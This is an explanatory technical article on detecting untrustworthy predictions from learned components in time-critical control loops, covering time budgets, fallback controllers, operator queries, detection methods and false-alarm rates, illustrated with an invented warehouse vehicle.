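# Fallback values and human queries for outlier predictions in time-critical machine-learning systems

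## The choice a system faces when a prediction cannot be trusted

A control loop is a cycle of measuring, computing and acting that a machine repeats for as long as it runs. A thermostat runs a slow loop in which it reads the room temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. Cars, robots and automated insulin pumps run the same kind of cycle, some of them many times a second. A loop's period is the time from the start of one cycle to the start of the next, and its deadline is the latest moment when a cycle's result is still useful. A correct steering command that arrives after the deadline counts as a failure, because the machine has already had to act without it.

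In many of these loops, one step is now a learned component, a model (usually a neural network) that engineers fit to recorded examples because nobody can write out the rules it should follow. It takes in measurements and predicts a quantity, such as an object's position or speed. It returns a prediction for every input, even an outlier input, which is one unlike its training data, and that prediction may look normal. An outlier prediction is one that is implausible, or that comes from an input or model state for which engineers know the model is unreliable.

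Any check on a prediction must also finish before the deadline. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) cites an estimate that a driverless car must classify each camera frame within 33 ms, and compares this with an object detector of the time that took 25.5 ms per frame, leaving 7.5 ms to find and correct errors. The figures are old, but a check must still fit in the time the model leaves.

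### The warehouse vehicle

The following example and its numbers are invented. A driverless vehicle carries pallets through a warehouse. Every 100 ms, its learned component predicts a safe speed from camera images and the weight of the load. An ordinary motor controller then brings the vehicle to that speed. A pallet wrapped in clear film stands in the aisle. The training data included no such pallet, and the component keeps predicting full speed.

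The system can use the prediction anyway, which does no harm if the prediction is right but may cause a collision if it is wrong. It can instead use a fallback value, such as a fixed crawling speed, or hand over to a fallback controller, a simpler and better-understood program that might brake to a halt. Or it can send a human query, asking an operator whether the aisle is clear, and wait for the answer.

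A fallback reduces throughput whenever the prediction was sound, and sometimes it does further harm. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) warns that false alarms in automated insulin delivery bother the patient and might also create new hazards by triggering unnecessary corrections.

A better model would make the choice rarer without removing it. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee study covering knowledge up to the end of 2024, reports that the best image classifier reaches 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. It gives 10⁻⁹ as a common target error rate for safety-critical systems and concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The two error rates differ by a factor of thirty million, so a few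 more percentage points of accuracy would do little to close it. The comparison is loose, since ImageNet errors are counted per picture and safety standards often count failures per hour of operation. Still, at 36,000 predictions an hour, the warehouse vehicle would make 1,080 wrong predictions an hour with a 3% error rate, but only one in about three years of non-stop driving with an error rate of one in a billion.

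*Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around machine-learned models, advises designers not to treat a model's mistakes as random, because a model will mostly repeat the same mistake on the same input. The pallet looks much the same from one frame to the next, so the vehicle will probably get a run of bad predictions. One bad prediction would hardly matter, because the vehicle cannot change speed much in 100 ms, but a run of them eventually leads to a collision.

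### The time budget

In ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, the fault tolerant time interval is the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, and safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that time (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) divides the interval into time for detection and time for a reaction, which must succeed before the interval ends. A Texas Instruments safety manual for its microcontrollers (2023) likens the interval to the "process safety time" of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems.

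These definitions start from a fault in the equipment, whereas a learned component can go wrong with nothing broken. The arithmetic carries over all the same. For a system that substitutes a fallback it reads:

detection time + switching time + time to carry out the fallback ≤ time to harm

Suppose the vehicle would hit the pallet 3 s after the first bad prediction. Switching to the fallback controller takes 0.1 s and stopping takes 1.5 s, so the switch must begin within 1.4 s of that prediction. This 1.4 s is the time budget, the time between the first untrustworthy prediction and the moment harm can no longer be avoided. The monitor raises an alarm when an outlier score (a number that should rise as predictions become less trustworthy) crosses its threshold. This takes 0.3 s, or three cycles, which leaves 1.1 s to spare.

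Detection time depends partly on design choices. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports fault tests on a robot with on-board computers. The robot's diagnostics detected a hang in the neural-network chip in about 2 ms but took 2,010 ms to report a sensor fault, because the designers had set a 2,000 ms threshold to filter out passing noise. The same threshold would break the inequality for the warehouse vehicle, because 2.0 s, 0.1 s and 1.5 s add up to 3.6 s, and the vehicle would hit the pallet.

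Other software in the loop can also hide an error for a while. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching another that has stopped. A tracking program stores the objects that the detector has found and drops one only after nine missed detections in a row. Five more misses then lead to a crash. A monitor that reacted only when the tracker dropped the stopped car would have only five of the fourteen cycles left, or half a second at ten frames a second. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) uses the same frame rate to show more generally that the vehicle keeps travelling between the error and its detection, and that if the gap is too long, even full braking will not prevent a collision.

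The time to harm is the hardest term to determine. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but according to Jones and colleagues they judge the onset of the hazardous event subjectively. Jones and colleagues propose scoring a driving situation from 0 to 100, using factors such as proximity, relative speed and road conditions, and counting the hazard as begun once the score passes a threshold. The shortest interval found for each hazard becomes its limit. Choosing the threshold still requires some judgement. But taking the shortest interval is right, and the warehouse vehicle's 3 s must likewise be its worst case, not its average.

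### Where a person fits

A person would have at most 1.1 s to answer. Suppose operators take 10 s on average and their answer times follow an exponential distribution, a standard model in which the chance of an answer in the next second doesn't depend on how long the system has already waited. The share of answers that arrive within t seconds is then 1 − e^(−t/10), which is 0.104 for t = 1.1. About 10% of answers would therefore arrive in time, and in the other 90% of cases the vehicle would have to brake without one.

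The 10% estimate is too high, because the exponential model allows for answers within a tenth of a second, and a real operator needs longer than that to notice the query, look at the image and understand it. The inequality is slightly too strict, because a vehicle that brakes evenly covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. This vehicle could therefore begin to brake 0.75 s later and still stop short of the pallet. An operator would then have 1.85 s, and about 17% of answers would arrive in time. For 90% of answers to arrive within the original 1.1 s, the average answer would have to take less than half a second.

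The first safe action therefore usually cannot wait for a person to respond to the alarm. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also expects automatic systems to act before people do, but over a much longer period. *Early initiation of safety systems*, ONR's guidance for its inspectors, calls for engineered safety systems to keep a facility within safe limits without relying on operator action for roughly the first 30 minutes after the need for protection becomes apparent.

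The system can wait for a person's answer once the vehicle has stopped, or has slowed so far that the time to harm is long. Standing still is then the hold action, which is what the system does while it waits. On the same assumptions, 90% of answers arrive within 23 s and 95% within 30 s, and the vehicle blocks the aisle in the meantime. Stopping is generally safe in a warehouse aisle, though not everywhere. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train that prompts an operator, possibly a remote one, only when an obstacle has stayed in front of it for twenty seconds. The delay also spares the operator prompts about obstacles that move off by themselves, which helps because people who get too many prompts start to dismiss them unread.

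Some decisions can wait much longer than the vehicle's 1.4 s. If a model that sorts documents for a legal review gives a contract a doubtful label, the contract can go into a queue until a lawyer reads it. A short wait does no harm, although a backlog of unread contracts may become a problem by the end of the month. Asking a person first is therefore the sensible default, limited mainly by how many hours the lawyers have.

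### Manheim's safety envelopes

*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) treats this conflict as a general one for machine learning. Manheim argues that people have to be involved because learned systems fail in ways that call for human judgement. Attackers can craft inputs that mislead the systems, which also lack awareness of a changing context. But involving a person in each decision often defeats the purpose, since speed is a large part of the reason for using machine learning. Manheim sees little reason for an organisation content to work at human speed to use AI instead of simpler automation that offers the person predefined choices. Engineers cannot simply build systems that never fail in these ways. Manheim cites a proof that, in at least some cases, they cannot prevent adversarial examples, the inputs that attackers craft.

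He looks instead to safety envelopes, which are limits within which a system may act freely. The strongest kind comes with a proof of safety. For example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules for driverless cars, one of which requires each car to keep far enough behind the next to stop even if that car brakes as hard as is physically possible. Cars that all obey the rules provably never collide. Such a proof requires full knowledge of how the system and its surroundings behave. A circuit breaker gives a much weaker assurance but doesn't require that knowledge. On a financial exchange, it caps how far a price may move, whatever the cause.

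Manheim's own proposal, the dynamic safety envelope, lies between the two. Automated monitoring, possibly together with human overseers, sets the limits and revises them as conditions change. These revisions can happen at human speed while the machine operates at its own speed within the current limits.

In the warehouse, a provable safeguard might be a rule that the vehicle never drives too fast to stop within the clear distance ahead. A circuit breaker might cut the motor after any hard jolt. Under a dynamic envelope, a shift supervisor might lower the speed limit in an aisle where people are taking stock. The supervisor can take five minutes to choose the limit instead of having to answer within 1.1 s, and the vehicle then applies it every 100 ms.

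Manheim illustrates the idea with software that bans propaganda accounts automatically. An attacker could feed it messages designed to make it ban innocent users. A statistical test for sudden changes in the accounts' behaviour could halt the software, or keep the new messages out of its training data, until someone has checked. The paper is short and contains no experiment. Manheim knew of no existing system of this kind and described the approach as essentially a stop-gap. The approach also relies heavily on automatic detection, so a rule about clear distance does not help if the distance comes from the same camera model that missed the film-wrapped pallet.

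### Engineering around an unreliable component

The National Academies treat this as a problem of system design. They write that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect", so engineers have to meet the required failure rate using components that individually fail too often. They suggest mechanisms that detect faults, sensors such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) that can perform well when camera-based recognition fails, and components that report their uncertainty in each case. They also recommend giving each learned component its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar for the component to process reliably.

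For the first moments after such an alarm, the committee favours caution and more sensing. If a vehicle's vision system cannot identify an object 100 m ahead, the vehicle should slow down and move closer, which may allow the system to recognise the object. If the object is of an unknown kind and looks capable of moving, the vehicle should leave it a very wide margin. Slowing down lengthens the time to harm and may improve the next prediction. At a quarter of its full speed, the warehouse vehicle would need 12 s to cover the distance it normally covers in 3 s, so an operator might well answer before it had to stop.

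According to the National Academies, the system should ideally also record what was new about the situation so that engineers can add it to the training data and retrain the model. This process takes days or months, so it cannot help with the first film-wrapped pallet the system encounters, though the next one may no longer be an outlier.

The committee acknowledges that a network learns only the features its training task required, so a new object that differs in other ways can pass as familiar. Novelty detectors are also hard to test, because anyone who collects novel inputs will usually want to train the model on them, after which they are no longer novel. In conventional systems, extra safeguards routinely make up for weak components, but the National Academies caution that they may not fully do so in machine-learning systems, and that researchers have largely neglected how these systems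 recover from unexpected conditions. The study is a research agenda and reports no trial of a complete system of this kind. The committee also notes that a human controller can lose track of the situation and act wrongly, a risk that remains even when the vehicle has stopped and the operator has plenty of time.

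## Detecting an outlier prediction

A monitor can look for three signs of trouble: an input unlike the training data, a model that is uncertain, or an output that is implausible in itself. Each can occur without the other two. Suppose the warehouse vehicle has a top speed of 2 m/s, and its engineers have trained four more networks on the same data so they can compare five predictions.

The warehouse replaces its white lamps with yellow ones. None of the training images has this tint, but all five networks still predict the right speed. In another aisle, with familiar lighting, a pallet sticks out of its bay by almost exactly the distance at which the vehicle has to slow down. The training data include many such pallets, but the networks place the limit a few centimetres apart, so three predict 2.0 m/s and two predict 0.8 m/s. The vehicle can drive at either speed. On a familiar ramp, where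 the image is ordinary, all five networks predict 2.5 m/s. This vehicle cannot drive that fast, but the engineers took the training speeds for the ramp from an older, faster vehicle.

The yellow lamps made the input an outlier, but the prediction was not wrong. A monitor that checked only for unfamiliar images would have missed the wrong prediction on the ramp, because the input there was ordinary.

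### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Much of the research on monitors concerns outlier inputs, which the literature calls out-of-distribution data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's real task is to reject wrong predictions, and that unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for error. To test how well it serves as one, they simulated a perfect detector of outlier inputs, which was easy because they had added the outliers to the test data themselves. They used three collections of small images, nine sets of outlier inputs for each collection (new kinds of object, altered images and adversarial examples) and two network designs, for a total of 54 scenarios.

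Even the perfect detector missed some of the network's errors, because the network also got some ordinary test images wrong. When the outlier inputs showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half the scenarios. It did worse on altered images and adversarial examples, where it also rejected many correct predictions. In one illustration, a network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, and 80.4% after a moderate change in brightness. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one. There is also no obvious level of brightness at which an image stops being ordinary, whereas anyone with labelled test data can check whether a prediction is wrong.

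A test of a monitor should report both the share of wrong predictions and the share of correct predictions that it rejects. Guérin and colleagues found that six well-known monitors ranked differently by their ability to catch errors than by their ability to recognise outlier inputs, so results on recognising outliers are a poor guide to choosing a monitor for catching errors.

### Distance to the training examples

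The usual way to measure how unfamiliar an input is uses the network's own features, the numbers it computes in its next-to-last layer. Raw pixels would be a poor basis, since two pictures of the same aisle can differ in almost every pixel. Engineers first run the training examples through the network and store the features. They then calculate the mean features μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new input with features z, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

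D² = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each difference relative to the normal variation. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 to D² for the first feature and 25 for the second. Because the warehouse vehicle predicts a speed rather than a class, its engineers could group the training examples into speed bands or use a single mean.

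The nearest-neighbour method uses individual training examples instead of class means. Its score is the distance from z to the k-th closest training example, where k might be 10. It works better when the training data form irregular clusters, but the monitor has to store the examples and search them in every cycle.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that a large feature distance is ambiguous. Because the features come from inside the model, an unusual value may mean that the input was unfamiliar or that the model misread a familiar one. The distinction hardly matters if the system only has to reject wrong predictions, but it matters to engineers who have to decide afterwards whether to collect more data or repair the model.

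An outlier can also lie a small distance from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in the network's feature space. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537 at picking out the dogs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

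In further tests, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet and gave a simple classifier an unfair advantage by training it on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. It still could not fully separate the two in the harder collections, which suggests that the features lacked the necessary information. Where that information was present, most of the other features interfered with detection. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions improved its score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but they could find these directions only by looking at the unfamiliar images. In one network they examined closely, the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others.

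### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble is a group of models, typically with the same design, that engineers train separately from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where the training data leave little room for choice, and may diverge elsewhere. For M models with predictions f₁ to f_M, the combined prediction is the mean f̄, and the outlier score is the standard deviation s:

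s² = [(f₁ − f̄)² + … + (f_M − f̄)²] / (M − 1)

For the pallet that sticks out of its bay, the five predictions are 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 0.8 and 0.8 m/s. Their mean is 1.52 m/s and s is 0.66 m/s. None of the networks predicted the mean, and it is too fast if the two lower predictions are right, but it looks reasonable on its own. Unlike a feature distance, s is in metres per second, so engineers can compare it directly with the error the vehicle can tolerate.

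Ensembles are one of several ways to get a spread of predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, sorts the methods into five families: Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, cheaper approximations of ensembles, and methods that need only one pass through the network. It also distinguishes the method that produces the spread from the measure that summarizes it as a score. The standard deviation suits a predicted speed, while a monitor for a classifier might count the models that voted against the winning class.

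A test on data from Google's servers suggests that the spread of a model's predictions can help distinguish unfamiliar inputs it handles well from those it handles badly. In *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (2026), Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues used a Bayesian neural network to predict how much memory bandwidth a server would use. Such a network learns a range of values for each weight and samples repeatedly from these ranges to produce many predictions. On the two server types used for training, the average error was 8.0% and the standard deviation was 1.0 GB/s. On two of the three types the network had never seen, the errors were only slightly larger, at 12.8% and 11.8%, and the standard deviations stayed low, at 1.9 and 3.4 GB/s. On the third, the error was 56.0% and the standard deviation was 15.0 GB/s. A rule that rejected every unseen server type would have discarded two useful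 sets of predictions. However, these results are averages over whole server types, and only three of those were new to the network, so they do not show how well the standard deviation identifies individual bad predictions.

### Rules for a plausible output

A plausibility check needs no statistics from the training data. Engineers write down what they know about the quantity and compare each output with it. For the predicted safe speed v in the current cycle, the vehicle's monitor could apply three rules:

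- Range: v must lie between 0 and 2 m/s.
- Rate of change: v may exceed the previous cycle's prediction by at most 0.1 m/s.
- Agreement with a second sensor: 0.4v + v²/(2b) must not exceed d, the clear distance that an ultrasonic sensor measures, where b is the braking rate.

The range rule catches the 2.5 m/s on the ramp. The rate rule limits only increases, because a sudden fall may be right if someone has stepped into the aisle. A sudden rise may also be right once the person has stepped away, but responding to it a few cycles late does almost no harm.

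The agreement rule adds the distance the vehicle covers during the 0.4 s for detection and switching to its braking distance. The vehicle stops from 2 m/s in 1.5 s, so its deceleration b is 1.33 m/s². At full speed it covers 0.8 m before braking and 1.5 m while braking, so the rule rejects a prediction of 2 m/s when the sensor measures less than 2.3 m of clear aisle. A real rule would add a margin for sensor error. The agreement rule is the only one of the three that can catch the film-wrapped pallet, because a steady prediction of full speed is within range and never jumps.

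Dario and colleagues describe similar checks for object detectors, which look for objects with an impossible size or position, or objects that appear and vanish between frames. They note that such checks tend to be specific to one application and require expert knowledge of it. However, the checks take very little computing time, and engineers can explain every rejection.

### Conformal intervals

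Conformal prediction puts an interval around a numerical prediction and, under one assumption, guarantees how often the interval contains the true value. The engineers choose a miss rate α, say 10%, and set aside n calibration examples that they did not use for training and for which they know the right answer. They then proceed as follows:

1. For each calibration example, calculate the error |y − ŷ|, the gap between the true value y and the prediction ŷ.
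2. Sort the errors and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For each new prediction ŷ, return the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If q is 0.3 m/s and the vehicle's network predicts 1.2 m/s, the interval runs from 0.9 to 1.5 m/s.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The error on the new example is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, the error is no larger than q and the interval contains the true value. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the intervals are wider.

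The assumption fails when the environment changes. Once a supplier starts to wrap its pallets in clear film, errors on the new pallets tend to rank near the top, and the interval may miss far more than 10% of the time. This goes unnoticed unless someone keeps collecting true values. Successive camera frames are a problem even in a stable warehouse, because the vehicle may see the same awkward pallet 30 times in a row. A miss rate of 10% over the year can then consist of a few long runs in which every interval is wrong. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so intervals that are always right in empty aisles and always wrong in front of one rare kind of pallet can still meet it.

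The basic version is also weak as a detector because every interval has the same width, so it cannot mark one prediction as more doubtful than another. Gohil and colleagues let the width vary by giving each calibration error a weight of e^(−distance/τ), where distance is measured from the calibration input to the new input and τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The interval becomes wide where similar inputs produced large errors. However, the ranking argument does not directly cover these weights, and when no calibration example resembles the new input, the width still depends on the nearest examples.

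### Recent comparisons

Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on a small object detector that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others showing runways it had not seen. The detector got 20.2% of the test images wrong under a strict standard for how closely its predicted outline had to fit the runway.

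One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within the approach for which the engineers had designed the system. Another measured four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The last compared the detector's internal values with those from correct detections in training. The paper gives rejections as shares of all images. Dividing them by the numbers of wrong and correct predictions gives a clearer picture:

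| Monitor | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values of the model | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

Only the monitor of internal values is clearly better than chance. A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same percentage in both columns, and the other two monitors come close to that. Together, the three reject 41% of all images and catch 48% of the errors, while random rejection at that rate would catch 41%. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since each catches errors the others miss, but they conclude that systems with these monitors would not be available often enough for safety-critical use.

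The researchers also tested the monitors on artificially degraded images. With heavy noise, the runway detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the image-property monitor reasonably rejected all of them. With light noise, it also rejected almost every image, although the detector was still right on 68%. In light fog, it rejected 41% of the correct predictions but only 37% of the wrong ones. The monitor of internal values had the opposite weakness and caught only 6% of the errors under heavy noise, apparently because disturbances that disrupted the model also disrupted this monitor.

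Results for classifiers are more encouraging, though uneven. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2024), proposed that a classifier in a critical system should withhold doubtful outputs instead of always returning its best guess. Their terms make the exchange explicit. If ε is the original error rate, φ_m the share of outputs that the system withholds and that would have been wrong, and ε_w the rate of errors that still get through, then

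ε = φ_m + ε_w

The system also withholds some correct outputs, φ_c, so the total withheld is φ = φ_m + φ_c. An ideal monitor would have φ_m = ε and φ_c = 0. The ratio φ_m/ε is the share of errors the monitor catches, and φ_m/φ is the share of withheld outputs that are incorrect.

The same group measured these quantities in a longer study with the same main title, *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025). For tabular data, they used five standard classifiers and three datasets, covering network attacks, software errors and failures on a metro train. They left some kinds of attack or failure out of the training data, so these appeared only in the test data. One monitor checked the inputs with a second classifier, another rejected any output to which the main classifier gave a probability below 0.8, and a third combined both checks.

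On the network data, the combined monitor reduced the error rate of a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) from 12.3% to 2.5%, but it withheld 22.3% of all outputs, and only 43.9% of these would have been wrong. On the software errors, it reduced the error rate from 6.2% to 1.4% and withheld 9.2% of outputs, about half of which would have been wrong. On the metro data, the error rate fell from 12.6% to nearly zero, and more than 99% of the withheld outputs would have been wrong. The failure missing from the training data made up about 12% of that test set, close to the original error rate, so it probably caused most of the errors. Checking inputs works very well when nearly all errors have an unfamiliar cause that is easy to recognise.

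The probability check alone was erratic. It caught none of the errors of a single decision tree, because the tree reported a probability of 100% for every output. With logistic regression, a simpler statistical classifier, the same threshold cut errors on the network data from 24.5% to 1.7% but withheld 62.1% of the outputs. A probability of 0.8 evidently means different things in different models, and engineers have to test the threshold separately for each. (The choice of threshold is a subject in its own right, which the next section takes up.)

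On photographs the pattern was reversed. The input checks withheld few predictions and caught few errors, but monitors that included the probability check did better. The best of them rejected 89.6% of the errors on one image collection. If the warehouse vehicle made 1,080 wrong predictions an hour and its monitor did equally well, about 112 would still get through each hour. On a collection of flower pictures, only 30% to 40% of the rejections were justified.

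Zoppi and colleagues originally stated that withholding outputs could never make a classifier more accurate. Khokhar and colleagues found an exception. They trained another classifier on the outputs of several monitored classifiers, and it learned that a rejection often indicates an anomaly. A rejection therefore helps identify the correct answer in a task where the only options are normal and anomalous. This does not apply to tasks with many possible answers.

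A monitor's performance also depends slightly on which examples it is fitted to. When Guérin and colleagues fitted one type of monitor only to the training examples that the network had classified correctly, the average share of errors the monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in unjustified rejections.

### Computing time

If the vehicle's five networks run one after another and each takes 30 ms, the ensemble takes 150 ms. The 100 ms cycle ends before the score is ready, and if the computer processed every frame, it would fall another 50 ms behind with each one.

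Five processors could run the networks in parallel and finish in little more than 30 ms, but they would need about five times the hardware and energy. A vehicle with one processor could run three networks in 90 ms, but this leaves 10 ms for everything else and makes the estimate of the spread less reliable. It could also run its main network in every cycle, together with one of the other four in turn. This takes 60 ms per cycle, but the full set of comparisons takes four cycles, or 0.4 s, and the delay uses part of the 1.4 s time budget.

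Monte Carlo dropout saves memory but not time, because it runs a single network several times, switching off a random selection of its units in each run. The spread of the results is the score. Engineers can add it to many existing networks without retraining them. However, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), it often underestimates the model's uncertainty, and its results depend on how many units it switches off. In experiments on outlining objects in images, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that returns diminished only beyond 20 to 30 runs. At 30 ms each, 20 runs would take 600 ms. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for such methods, reports 23 billion operations per prediction for one of its baseline networks, 93 billion for an ensemble and 233 billion for Monte Carlo dropout.

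To reduce computation, some methods try to obtain the spread from one pass. Distillation trains a single network to reproduce both the mean and the spread of an ensemble. The vehicle then needs 30 ms again, but the spread is itself a learned prediction, which may be wrong on exactly those inputs that are unlike the training data. A multi-input, multi-output network combines several predictors in one. In the *Torch-Uncertainty* comparison, it needed only 2% more operations than the baseline, but on the same task its accuracy was 26% instead of 40%. Gohil and colleagues describe Bayesian networks that calculate the spread in one pass by carrying a variance through every layer, which takes more memory than an ordinary network.

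An ensemble can be too large for a device's memory even when there is time to run it. *TCUQ* (2025) tests detectors on microcontrollers, where an ensemble of five may not fit. Its own method uses a single pass and estimates uncertainty from how consistent the model's signals remain over a short series of inputs. This could work well for predictions that change from frame to frame, but the film-wrapped pallet produces the same wrong speed in every frame, so it would look consistent.

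The fastest loops leave almost no choice of detection method. Gohil and colleagues studied a program that decides within a few microseconds which of two storage drives should handle a request. Computing the distance to the mean of the training data took about 7 µs, and running a Bayesian network took 238 µs. The distance-weighted conformal method took about 500 µs with 1,000 calibration examples. With 100 examples it was faster but classed 99.84% of requests as uncertain, which made it useless. For the warehouse vehicle, all three times would be negligible beside the 30 ms its network takes, though larger inputs and models would increase them.

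In a design that Khokhar and colleagues call recovery blocks, the system runs monitored classifiers in sequence, moving to the next only if the current one withholds its output. Placing fast classifiers first keeps the average time low. But the doubtful cases, which the monitor exists to catch, take longest because they run through the whole sequence. The vehicle's engineers must therefore fit the worst case, not the average, into the 100 ms. A watchdog timer, which rejects any output that arrives unusually late or early, adds almost no computing time, but it detects only faults that affect the running time.

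### Confident errors

A monitor cannot detect some errors with any score it computes from the model. Suppose the shiny film on a pallet mirrors the floor and the shelves, and the network computes the same features for the pallet as for an empty aisle. Any score that depends only on these features is then the same for both, so a monitor that accepts the empty aisle also accepts the pallet. Moving the threshold does not help, because a threshold that rejected the pallet would also reject every empty aisle. This applies to Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance, and also to a classifier's probabilities, which, as Li and colleagues point out, the network calculates from the same features.

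An ensemble partly avoids this problem, because each network has its own features and one of them may respond to film. But all five networks learned from the same images, in which film never mattered, so they may well agree on the wrong speed. Even monitors selected for their diversity share errors. Khokhar and colleagues selected six monitored classifiers for tabular data that complemented one another, and each pair still made errors on the same input in 1% to 6% of cases.

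*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes looking more directly inside the model. It cites guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, that calls for monitoring a model's internal representation of the situation as well as its input and output. The proposed monitor identifies the meaningful features that a landing system's output relies on and discards the prediction if they are absent. This could catch a normal-looking image that yields a confident output for the wrong reasons. It would not catch the mirrored aisle, because the features for clear floor are present even though there is no floor there.

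The remaining option is to use evidence from outside the model, as the agreement rule does with its ultrasonic sensor. A second camera would probably record the same reflection, and shiny film can deflect a lidar's beam so that too little light returns. Sound reflects from film much as it does from cardboard, so the ultrasonic sensor would still measure the distance to the pallet. This works only if the pallet comes within the sensor's range early enough for the vehicle to stop.

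## Turning scores into alarms in a repeating loop

Researchers usually report a monitor's false alarms as a share of the normal examples in a test set. In a loop, the number of false alarms per hour also depends on how often the system makes a prediction. The warehouse vehicle makes 36,000 predictions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Braking takes 1.5 seconds, and the vehicle then has to accelerate again, so it would spend much of its time stopping and starting.

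Nearly all the alarms would be false, because bad predictions are rare. Suppose one prediction in 100,000 is a true outlier and the monitor catches 95% of them. It would then raise 0.34 real alarms and 360 false ones an hour, so only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real. Catching every outlier would improve this only to about one in 1,000. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 predictions.

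Published monitors are far from such rates. The strongest monitor in *TRIM* (2026), which checks a network that locates objects in three dimensions, had a false-alarm rate of 24% when it caught half the errors and 76% when it caught 95% of them. The monitor for fleets of driverless vehicles in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) detected 23.4% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The paper concludes that this fits a strict budget for examining false alarms, but whether it does depends on how often the monitor produces a score. At ten scores a second, a 1% rate again means 360 false alarms an hour.

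A more useful measure is the number of separate false alarms per hour. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors that predict whether a driving program's planned path will lead to a collision. They counted a run of consecutive alarms as one event, since one situation usually causes several. With one false alarm every two minutes, their best monitor detected between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the driving program. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. They could not measure a rate as low as one an hour, because their test data contained only 50 minutes of driving. If false alarms occur at random, it takes at least three hours or so of driving without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one an hour.

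### Several alarms in a row

The simplest remedy is to stop the vehicle only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, so the vehicle stops needlessly about once in 28 hours. The rule adds 0.2 s of delay because the vehicle waits for the third bad prediction. It misses isolated outliers, but these do little harm. If the true outliers come in runs of 30, as they would during a 3 s approach to a film-wrapped pallet, the vehicle meets one run about every 83 hours, and about one stop in four is for a real outlier.

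Successive frames show almost the same scene, so whatever causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) reports a simulated drive in which the monitor could not accurately reproduce a speed-limit sign, and its scores stayed unusual until the car had passed it.

Suppose 1% of normal predictions still cause an alarm, but after one false alarm the next prediction has an 80% chance of causing another. The 360 false alarms an hour then form 72 runs with an average length of five, and 64% of the runs reach a length of three. The vehicle stops needlessly 46 times an hour, over a thousand times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Engineers should therefore count runs of false alarms in recordings of normal driving instead of multiplying probabilities.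 The gain from using more frames can be small. In *TRIM*, using eight frames instead of one reduced the false-alarm rate of one version of the monitor only from 83% to 77% at 95% detection.

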